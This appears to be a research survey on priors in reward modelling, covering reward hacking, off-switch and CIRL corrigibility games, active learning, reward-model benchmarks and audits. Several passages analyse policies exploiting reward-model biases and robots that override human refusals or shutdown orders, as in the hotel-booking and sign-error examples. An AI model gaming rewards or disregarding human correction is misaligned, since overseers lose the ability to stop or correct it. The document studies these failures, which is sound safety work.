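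*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the prior into the reward model itself. The model scores an answer by summing over many of its features. Each feature has a strength in that answer and a weight shared by all answers, and neither can be negative. Priors pull both towards zero, so a feature should affect the score only if the labels support it.

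As n grew in their best-of-n test, an ordinary reward model chose answers that a gold model scored lower, while the new model's scores stayed in line with the gold model's. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model trained on 1,000 labelled examples matched the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 20,000.

The prior reduced length bias, which policies can easily exploit. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Some length bias probably remains, since an accurate reward model should tend to give higher scores to the shorter answers in that set.

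This result supports priors that assume a feature does not matter until labels show that it does. It provides little evidence about priors based on a language model's guess or other people's tastes, which can add a preference that the labels do not contain.

The evidence from full policy training is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two Llama-based policies with PPO and report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the individual scores they list give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the first policy's gain comes from a single trivia test, and on the second policy four of the five rival methods had higher averages. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred the first trained policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time. Training seems to have helped that policy, but the experts did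 not compare it with one trained on an ordinary reward model, so we can't tell from their judgements how much of the improvement came from the prior.

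## Deciding when the system should ask a person

A prior affects both a system's estimates and the uncertainty it calculates for them. In the running example with four labels per kind, a system that assumes the true averages have a standard deviation of 5 calculates a typical error of 4.5 points. If their standard deviation is really 15, the typical error is about 12 points, but the system still calculates 4.5. A system that asks a person only when its calculated error is large would then ask too rarely.

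An ordinary reward model gives each answer a score with no measure of uncertainty, so it provides no basis for deciding when to ask a person. This question arises in systems that estimate their uncertainty, either to decide whether to act without approval or to choose which labels to request.

### The gain from asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to study a robot's decision to act. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

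If the person always judges correctly, they stop the action exactly when U is negative. For a robot that would otherwise act,

gain from asking = chance that U is negative × average harm when it is

If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the gain is s × φ(μ/s) − μ × Φ(−μ/s), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. In the table, the action has an expected value of 1.

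| Spread (s) | Chance of harm | Average harm if it occurs | Gain from asking | Gain if asking costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.19 | 0.004 | −0.05 |

If a person judges perfectly and answering takes no time or effort, the gain from asking is never negative, so a robot has no reason to avoid it. But answers do take time. The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot as practically useless if it asks permission before it picks up each mug. If asking reduces the gain by 0.05, the robot with a spread of 0.5 acts without asking. If an overly strong prior has reduced its spread from 2 to 0.5, it gives up a net gain of 0.35 each time. The overly narrow ranges from Arcanjo's language model would leave a robot almost no reason to ask.

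Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the person may be wrong

People sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. For a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from asking is then

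s² × (sensitivity of the person's decision to U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

Sensitivity is the average increase in the probability of approval when U rises by one unit. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overrules it at random. A narrow prior shrinks the first term, so the robot has more reason to treat a refusal as a mistake.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant decides whether to book a hotel for Alice. Its distribution for the booking's value is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, it would book even after a refusal. The refusal leaves only a 16% chance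 that Alice would like the hotel, but the average benefit if she does is nine times the average loss if she doesn't.

In an earlier version of the example, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the value lies between −40 and 60, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 31%. Both ranges are 100 wide, so the thresholds differ only because the ranges have different centres.

A system can be right to ignore a refusal that is probably a mistake, and Neth accepts that this reasoning seems fine if the prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to protect people from a badly specified reward, and that protection depends on a well-specified prior, which is probably just as hard to provide.

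Later work adds conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a person who is not fully rational will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. A better prior would therefore not guarantee that a system asks.

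### When the model leaves out the truth

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot models the person's reward as a weighted sum of features, estimates the weights from the orders so far, and takes the action that scores best. If its model and prior are right, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, because it can correct the person's mistakes.

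A robot that fits its reward weights to the person's orders alone, with only a loose limit on the weights' size, follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. A robot with a prior may refuse even the first order. Its actions also depend on how reliable it assumes the person is, because it relies mostly on the prior when it treats the orders as nearly random. The robot without a prior takes the same actions whatever reliability it assumes.

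Milli and colleagues then simulated robots that had no priors and worked from the wrong list of features. Robots that lacked features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Leaving out a feature is equivalent to a prior that fixes its weight at exactly zero, so the robot can't correct that weight however many orders the person gives.

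Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether weights fitted to each order alone would reproduce that order. If the weights often fail to do so, the robot keeps obeying. The test relies on a property of robots without priors, and they know of no equally simple check for a robot that uses one.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a robot can be very uncertain and still ignore a person. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind these games. In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into 54. That system doesn't know whether the action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1, so it takes the action even if the person orders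 it to shut down or do something else. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the person would do better not to use the system.

Carey's example concerns an error in the reward formula, but Carey notes that a wrong prior could produce the same failure. If the prior gives the true reward a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it. In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, someone suggested including many different models among the possibilities, which makes it less likely that the truth is missing but can't ensure that it is there. Carey also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues propose, because a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one would seem to predict every order perfectly. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module that works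 even if the rest of the system is wrong.

### A wrong centre or a narrow spread

Suppose that an action is really worth −1, the person judges correctly and asking costs 0.05.

| Robot's estimate | Spread | Does it ask? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (right) | 2 | Yes | The person stops the action: −0.05 |
| −1 (right) | 0.5 | No | The robot does nothing: 0 |
| 1 (wrong) | 2 | Yes | The person stops the action: −0.05 |
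| 1 (wrong) | 0.5 | No | The robot acts: −1 |

Whether the centre is right or wrong, a narrow spread makes the robot ask less often, but a missing question does harm only if the centre is wrong. A robot with a spread of 2 asks whenever its estimate is within about 3.1 of zero, while one with a spread of 0.5 asks only within about 0.45. A wrong centre can also prevent questions by moving the estimate out of the range where the robot asks, as in the hotel example, or cause unnecessary questions by moving the estimate into that range.

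A wide prior is also easier to correct. If ratings of the action have a standard deviation of 2, the wide prior carries as much weight as one rating, and the narrow prior as much as 16. On average, the robot therefore needs one rating to bring the wrong estimate down to zero under the wide prior and 16 under the narrow one. The narrow prior also gives the robot no reason to request those ratings.

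### How active learning chooses questions

Reward-model teams face a similar problem when they use active learning, which picks the questions expected to teach the model most. A common rule maximises information gain, which is the uncertainty about the rater's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew the rater's preferences exactly. The subtraction keeps teams from asking about pairs that the rater would choose between at random.

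For example, suppose a model has two hypotheses about a rater's preferences. The rater picks output A 90% of the time under the first and 10% under the second.

| Probability the model gives the first set | Predicted chance of A | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 98% | 88% | 0.05 bits |

If the second set is the true one, the model in the second row is badly wrong and would benefit more from the question. But the rule assigns the question only about a tenth of the value, so other questions will usually be asked first. If the model gave the first set a probability of 100%, the calculated gain would be zero.

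*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Active learning can't reliably find such errors, because the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal them. Asking a person only when several reward models disagree also misses the errors the models share. *Helping or Herding?* describes five exploits that every model in the group rewarded, including one in which the outputs doubled in length.

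The same limit applies when the question goes to another AI system. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends a comparison to a stronger language model only if the reward model is uncertain, so a confident error never reaches the judge. Measuring uncertainty is also difficult. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call it a key challenge for large reward models and make it practical by tracking uncertainty in only a few directions in the network's parameters.

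Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, prove that for many common selection rules, a small error in the prior causes only a small loss. They also varied the spread of a prior centred at zero. On seven text-classification tasks, the average score over the first 150 labels fell from 83.4 with the widest prior to 73.5 with the narrowest. An equal mixture of four spreads scored 82.7, so it is a sensible choice for a designer who does not know the right spread. A narrow prior also makes the classifier fit its labels less closely, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall came from poorly chosen questions. Active learning still beat random selection when both used the same narrow prior.

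### Keeping the prior firm only where the teaching was good

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) sets the prior's strength separately for each feature. A person first demonstrates a task to a robot, such as carrying a mug past a laptop. The person may pay little attention to some features, such as the mug's distance from people. The robot uses an earlier method to sort the features into three classes, partly by how much they vary in the demonstrations. A language model produces ten votes on whether each feature matters to the task.

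| Class of feature | Prior's centre | Prior's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The weight learned from the demonstrations | As firm as the demonstrations support |
| Poorly taught | Zero | None |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Firm, and firmer if more of the votes agree |

The robot then selects pairs of movements by information gain and asks the person to choose one from each pair. Most of its uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so it picks pairs that differ on them. Ordinary active learning starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to show, including misleading weights for these features, and uses its first questions to correct those weights.

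Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features in simulation and scored each method by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. Their prior beat ordinary active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a single combination, so the averages are a better guide to what a designer should expect. Making the prior firm only for irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading weights.

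They also ran a study in which 12 people answered ten questions per task. The new prior significantly improved the learned reward, as did explaining to people which feature the robot was unsure about. Each helped about equally alone, and combining them worked best. The explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct classes and told participants the four goals of the task, so the study did not test whether the robot can find its own gaps.

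In simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, the score with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature alone gave no information about how to balance it against the others. Some participants also disliked being told to concentrate on one feature.

Errors in sorting the features carry over into the prior. If the robot classes a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discards a good estimate and starts with a lower score, as happened in some simulations. Because the prior for that feature is flat, the robot then asks about it and gradually recovers what it lost. Merker and colleagues do not report separate results for the opposite mistake, but it should be harder to correct. If the robot classes a poorly taught feature as well taught, or a relevant one as irrelevant, the prior stays concentrated around a wrong weight, and the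 robot, choosing questions by information gain, asks about other features. Merker and colleagues suggest updating the classes as answers arrive, but the answers may provide little evidence about a feature if the chosen pairs hardly differ on it.

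## Reading reward-model benchmarks

A reward model can be confidently wrong without showing any sign of it, so developers also test reward models on benchmarks, which are public sets of prompts and answers already labeled to show which answer is better. The usual metric is the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the better answer first. A prior can greatly change the scores a reward model gives to answers without changing that share. It can also raise the share while making the model worse for some raters.

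### What the main benchmarks measure

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to RewardBench, the most widely used reward-model benchmark at the time. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots. In most domains, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and earns a point if it gives the only correct answer the highest score, so random guessing would earn 25%.

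| Domain | Prompts | How the developers settled which answer is right | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the instruction | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written rules and human checks | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
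| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

The Ties domain has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for having a wider score gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, which is 84.1 for the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. If every prompt counted equally, its score would be 88.7.

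Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers because preferences are subjective. A high score is therefore evidence that a reward model recognises correct and safe answers, but not that it treats unusual raters well.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests personal preferences instead. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the user who asked it wanted from an answer. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Gemini-3-Flash was also the best reward model, picking the right answer for 75.9% of lifestyle questions, 75.5% of questions on society and 72.4% of those on the arts.

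The reward models received no information about the user, so these figures show only how often general taste happens to match a person's criteria. When Gemini received the criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Some of the correct choices may not reflect personal taste, since human raters also rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower, out of five, for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

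In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the prompt states the preference, for example by asking for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The best results among 24 reward models were 70% when choosing between two answers and 49% when choosing among four. The benchmark uses no real raters, so it measures whether a reward model follows a stated preference, not whether it can learn one from labels.

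PRISM, the collection that Raj used, identifies each of its 1,500 participants, so researchers can calculate results for each rater. But researchers choose their own test pairs, which makes scores hard to compare. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that a reward model shared by all users scored 77.9% when tested on one pair per user and 64.5% on all the test pairs.

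### Why pair accuracy misses a rater's slope and offset

Raj's method, PEBS, replaces the reward model's score r with a × r + b, where a and b are a rater's shrunken slope and offset. For two outputs, A and B, the difference between the corrected scores is

(a × r_A + b) − (a × r_B + b) = a × (r_A − r_B)

The offset cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from another. If the multiplier a is positive, the output that scored higher before the correction still scores higher, so the ranking of any list stays the same. Averaging the corrected scores of several raters doesn't change the ranking either, because the average of several rising straight lines is another rising straight line. The correction also wouldn't affect results in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, since multiplying every gap by the same positive number doesn't change which gap is wider.

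A negative slope would reverse a rater's ranking, but Raj found only one such slope among the 1,394 raters, and it was only slightly negative. Shrinkage therefore left pair accuracy on PRISM at 0.6834 while reducing the error in predicted ratings.

The correction can improve calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted choices occur. Suppose a rater prefers A to B 73% of the time, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With a slope of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 73%, and the average log-loss is 0.58. With a slope of 4, it predicts 98%, and the log-loss rises to 1.09, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. Pair accuracy is 73% with either slope.

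Raj also used the corrected reward to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on them. Pair accuracy on unseen raters rose by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. This is consistent with the proof, because the new policy has its own reward function. But if each pair comes from one rater and training uses only which response was preferred, the uncorrected reward would have produced almost exactly the same labels. So the gain may come from relabelling rather than shrinkage.

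### Shrinkage that does change rankings

Other kinds of shrinkage can change pair accuracy. Pulling the scores for different types of reply towards a common centre can change their order when some types have more labels than others, as it did for the infection rates in El Salvador.

Shrinking the weights on features can also change rankings, and this may raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for a minority. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters give formality a weight of +1 and the other ten give it −1. Each test pair contains a formal and an informal answer that are otherwise equal, and raters always choose according to their taste. The reward model therefore predicts a rater's choices correctly whenever its estimate of that rater's weight has the right sign. Suppose also that an estimate from one label has a standard deviation of 2, so that an estimate from four labels has a standard deviation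 of 1. The prior is centred on 0.8 and has variance τ² = 0.36.

| Labels per rater | All raters, own labels only | All raters, with the prior | The 90, with the prior | The 10, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 84% | 91% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 81% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Without the prior, the reward model is equally accurate for the majority and the minority. With four labels, the prior raises average accuracy by seven points but cuts minority accuracy from 84% to 11%. With 16 labels, it raises the average by only 0.3 points and still lowers minority accuracy by about 16 points.

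Real raters usually agree on more than this. If only one test pair in ten depended on formality and the reward model got the rest right, then with four labels the prior would raise average accuracy by 0.7 points but lower accuracy for the minority by 7.3 points. A team that saw only the average would probably adopt the prior.

### Averages that hid a loss

Published results show that a judge can have a good average despite a large loss in one domain, though none of these cases involves shrinkage. *VERA* (2026) adapts language-model judges to new data. On RewardBench 2, five of the six domains improved, but accuracy on safety fell from 81% to 50% for the smaller judge and to 57% for the larger one. The training had no separate safety objective. If the other five domains had each gained 6.2 points, the smaller judge's average would not have changed.

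*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports tests of reward models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful preferences. Two models built on Llama preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of test pairs on other subjects. Yet their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of an unmodified reward model built on Qwen. Developers often use open reward models unchanged, so an overall score is weak protection against a model that somebody has tampered with.

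A reward model can improve and still lose accuracy on part of a benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an attempt to remove biases from a reward model, tested on RM-Bench, which measures whether style interferes with a reward model's scoring of content. Average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.6%. Accuracy on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 42.4% to 52.6%. On easy pairs, where style favours the better answer, it fell from 87.6% to 82.0%. A model that relies less on style should miss some easy pairs that it previously got right only because of style.

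### From benchmark score to policy

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The score was much less informative about PPO training, which they tried with 17 reward models. Policies did about equally well with any suitable reward model that scored between roughly 50 and 68. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored high.

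The difference makes sense because best-of-16 selection uses only answers that a fixed policy already writes, while training leads the policy to write new ones. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with policy results.

The link may be even weaker for personal reward models. Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each word as the policy writes. They measured policy accuracy, or how often the combined score of the policy and the reward model ranks a user's preferred answer above the other. The table shows some of their results for the smallest policy on TLDR, a dataset of preferences between summaries.

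| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE (personal) | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MPU-Avg (personal) | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| One model for everyone | 73.7% | 58.8% |
| VPL (personal) | 68.7% | 59.8% |
| No reward model | – | 62.0% |

Kendall's τ, unrelated to the τ in the shrinkage formula, measures the agreement between the two rankings. It is the share of method pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On TLDR it ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 across three policy sizes, so of two reward models, the one with higher pair accuracy also gave higher policy accuracy only about 54% to 66% of the time. On PRISM it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. Only eight methods on TLDR have both scores, so the estimates are imprecise, but they give a designer little reason to choose a personal reward model by its pair accuracy.

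Policy accuracy is still measured on existing answers. To test new ones, Rezk and colleagues had policies write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Guiding the largest policy with a shared reward model (85% pair accuracy) or a personal one (66%) gave almost identical word overlap, 45.96 and 45.97. The policy alone scored 45.46, and showing it relevant examples of the user's preferences raised this to 48.90. However, the shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Optimised outputs therefore need to be evaluated with a measure that was not used to optimise them.

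These findings apply most directly to reward-guided decoding, which requires a reward model to score unfinished text. They don't show that pair accuracy is equally uninformative for best-of-n selection or PPO. Ma and colleagues tested both with six reward models and found rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 between scores on their benchmark and the quality of the resulting answers. With six models, correlations of this size are indistinguishable from zero, and the least accurate reward model produced the second-best results in both tests. Ma and colleagues nevertheless call their benchmark a faithful predictor, and it did better than two earlier ones.

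### What a benchmark would have to report

A benchmark would have to report four things to expose a prior's bias. Accuracy by rater would show which raters' preferences the reward model predicts less well, and accuracy by number of labels would show whether those losses are concentrated where the prior is strongest. Calibration would reveal changes that leave rankings intact. An independent judge's scores after optimisation would show whether a policy exploits the bias.

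| Source | By rater | By number of labels | Calibration | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | No, there are no raters | No | No, only relative gaps in Ties | Yes, in separate experiments |
| Ma and colleagues | No, one question per user | No | No | Yes, for six reward models |
| Zhou and Li | No, there are no raters | No | No | No |
| Rezk and colleagues | Only averages | Not for reward models | No | Yes |
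| Raj, on PRISM | Shares helped and hurt | Yes | Prediction error and log-loss | One brief trial |

Raj's evaluation comes closest, but it covers a single method and doesn't break down the policy results by rater. Other work on personal reward models provides some of the missing results. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports how accuracy and the quality of optimised responses vary with the number of answers a new user gives, including on PRISM, and *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports how accuracy varies with the number of examples per person. *P-GenRM* (2026) also evaluates policies trained on its reward model. *EXACT* (2026) calculates accuracy for each user but reports the average over users.

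Publishing a reward model's accuracy for each rater would not be enough if raters have few test pairs. If the model's true accuracy were 70% for every rater, it would still score 50% or less on ten pairs for about 15% of raters by chance. A benchmark needs more pairs per rater, or large enough groups of raters, to distinguish chance from consistently lower accuracy.

The most useful missing result is how good a policy's answers are, after training against the reward model, for raters with unusual preferences and few labels. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), limited and narrow feedback makes personal reward models easier for a policy to exploit. A prior should reduce that risk for typical raters, but for unusual ones it may replace exploitable noise with other people's preferences.

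## Auditing the reward model with human labels

Public benchmarks contain no labels from a designer's own raters, so the designer has to buy audit labels to find out whether a prior has misjudged any of those raters or any kind of reply. The designer keeps these labels out of training and uses them only to check the scores. Buying them uses up part of what the prior saved. In the running example, the designer buys four ratings instead of 20 for each of the 200 kinds of reply, which saves 3,200 ratings. If a sound audit needs more than 3,200 ratings, the designer would do better to drop the prior.

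### Checking the training labels against the prior

Before buying more labels, the designer can check whether the existing ones fit the prior. In *Checking for prior-data conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) say that a prior conflicts with the data when it puts most of its probability on values the data make implausible. They note that enough data will overcome such a prior, but more data cannot fix a wrong model of how the labels arise.

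*On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) describes the basic check, which is to calculate the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as unlikely as the one observed. In the running example, testing at the 5% level is almost the same as flagging every kind whose average label is more than two standard deviations from the centre.

Like that rule, the test detects the kind whose true average is 15 points above the centre only about 24% of the time. With 32 labels, the test would detect it 80% of the time. But a designer who tests all 200 kinds needs a stricter threshold to avoid many false alarms, and with the usual correction the test detects this kind less than 2% of the time, however many labels it has.

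More labels don't help because nothing is wrong with the prior. Fifteen points is three standard deviations of the true values, and about four in ten collections of 200 kinds will include at least one kind that far from the mean. This kind is consistent with the prior, yet its score is on average 12 points too low. A conflict test can show that a prior describes the population badly, but even a prior that describes it well can give one kind an inaccurate score.

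The calculated uncertainty doesn't reveal a conflict between the labels and the prior either. With a normal prior and normal noise, the calculated error stays at 4.5 points even if a kind's four labels average 60 points from the prior's centre. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) mentions this as a known weakness of standard priors. It also mentions proposals to use a set of priors, whose results diverge when the data contradict them.

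Using a conflict test to decide how much to borrow works poorly with little data. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) simulated clinical trials and found that these methods lost the most power relative to an ordinary test with the same false-positive rate. In one case study with 58 patients per group, one such method had 27% power, compared with 33% to 35% for two other ways of borrowing. The losses disappeared in large samples, where borrowing is least needed.

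### The price of finding one misjudged kind

An audit compares a score with fresh ratings instead of with the prior. To detect an error of b points with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, the auditor needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / b)²

ratings, where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of success. With σ = 20 and b = 12, n is 22. That assumes the auditor picked this kind in advance. If the auditor tests all 200 kinds and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, 1.96 becomes 3.66 and n rises to 57.

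The prior saved 16 labels on this kind. Collecting 22 labels for every kind would take 4,400, more than the 4,000 that would have made the prior unnecessary. Collecting 57 for every kind would take 11,400.

Showing that a score is right takes more labels than showing that it is badly wrong. After 22 ratings, the 95% interval for the error still extends 8.4 points each way. An approver who wants to know that the error is below 5 points needs at least 62 ratings, even if those ratings average exactly the reward model's score. It therefore makes sense for an audit to have three possible verdicts. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a study of language models that predict survey results, fixes an acceptable error in advance and classes each prediction as within it, outside it or unresolved. Of 14,388 predicted differences between countries, 48% were unresolved.

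Auditing individual raters is harder still. For the strict PRISM rater who sits 30 points below the average and has given six ratings, shrinkage leaves an error of about 13 points. Detecting that error would take about 25 more ratings from the same person, four times as many as they gave. Pooling raters, as researchers did with small hospitals, takes fewer ratings but can only detect error for the group as a whole.

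### Errors that cancel and errors that every reply shares

A much smaller audit compares the average score over all kinds with the average of some fresh ratings. This will not detect errors that come from shrinkage towards the overall mean. The reward model underrates kinds above the mean by 80% of their distance from it and overrates kinds below the mean by the same proportion, so the errors cancel in the average.

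To find the errors in the scores, the auditor has to sort the kinds by something that the prior left out. Sorting them by score hides the errors. If the prior is right, the kinds that score 3 points above the centre have true averages whose mean is also 3 points above it. One of them may really be 15 points above, but the others offset it, so a plot of ratings against scores shows no error.

Suppose instead that the centre is 10 points too high for every kind. Each score is then about 8 points too high, and ratings for any kind are evidence of the same error, so about 50 audit labels in total are enough to reveal it. This error takes the fewest labels to find, but it also does the least harm in policy training, because it adds the same amount to every score and so changes no choice between replies. It matters only when somebody compares a score with a fixed standard, such as a minimum for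 releasing an answer without human review.

Zerhoudi's results show how large these components can be. Six language models predicted how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's prediction from another's removes this constant part.

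Human data can also remove the error that stays constant across countries. Zerhoudi estimated this error for each question from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, which reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting corrections that belonged to other questions made the predictions worse, so the gain depended on matching each correction to its question. Neither method removes errors that the models share but that differ from country to country, which made up 21% of the total. A reward model that mispredicts one group's preferences has this type of error.

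### A wrong weight on a feature

Some errors affect many replies but not all. In the earlier example of a prior that favours length, the centre for long replies was 10 points too high, and 8 of those points remained in the scores. This error is harmful because a policy can raise its score by lengthening almost any reply. It is also easy to test for, because long replies share the error, so ratings of 100 different kinds of long reply can be combined to estimate it.

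The auditor measures the average gap between the reward model's score and the human rating, and compares this gap for long and short replies. Detecting a difference of 8 points takes about 200 audit labels, half of them on long replies. That is one label per kind, or 6% of the labels that the prior saved.

The auditor can use the same labels to test other features. Testing 1,000 features, each present in about half the replies, raises the number of labels needed only to about 630, even with a correction for the number of tests. Testing a rare feature with a random sample takes more labels, about 1,100 if one reply in 20 has the feature. If the auditor instead draws half the sample from replies with the feature, 200 labels are again enough.

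*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the work of thinking up features to test, starting from 50 pairs of responses. It proposes explanations for why the reward model scored one response in each pair higher. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if people disagreed with the reward model about that pair and the explanation passes a test based on edited responses. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining explanations.

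Fifty pairs are enough to reveal common biases. A bias that reverses the reward model's choice in 5% of pairs will appear at least once in 92% of samples of this size, but one that reverses 1% will appear in only about 40%. A bias that is rare at this stage may become common later, since training can make its trigger more frequent.

### What disagreement between reward models reveals

Teams often look for errors without buying labels, by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. This cannot reveal a prior's bias, as the running example shows. Suppose the designer repeatedly scores the kind whose true value is 15 points above the centre, using four fresh labels each time. The scores will average 3 points above the centre, with a standard deviation of 2, so nearly all of them will be between −1 and 7. If the designer strengthens the prior until w is 0.1, the disagreement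 halves while the bias grows from 12 points to 13.5.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) examined ensembles of five reward models. Policies exploited an ensemble less than they exploited a single model, especially when the ensemble's members came from separate pretraining runs. But policies still learned to exploit errors that all five models shared. Those trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

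They also warn against comparing raw scores. The Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, so two reward models can give every response a different score and still rank the responses to each prompt the same way. An auditor should compare differences between scores for the same prompt, or fix the constant during training, as they did by pushing the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

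Later work supports the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding members leads to the policy that suits the biased average reward. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using ensemble disagreement to choose what to label next did no better than choosing at random. Ensembles that save compute by sharing a pretrained model are especially prone to shared bias. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds one by freezing a single Gemma model and training only the scoring layers on top, 20,480 parameters in all. Disagreement among the members reflects differences in what they learned from the labels, but not errors in the pretrained features they all use.

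Disagreement can still help decide what people should check first. Zerhoudi's study counted a predicted difference between two countries as invalid if it was more than 10 percentage points off. An invalid difference caused more disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time. The figure was 71% for predictions about a single country, where the constant error doesn't cancel. But when Zerhoudi simulated sending the most disputed 20% of differences to people, the share of invalid ones among the rest fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%, not counting unresolved cases, so an overseer who accepted the rest would still have been wrong more often than not.

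### AI judges that make the same mistakes

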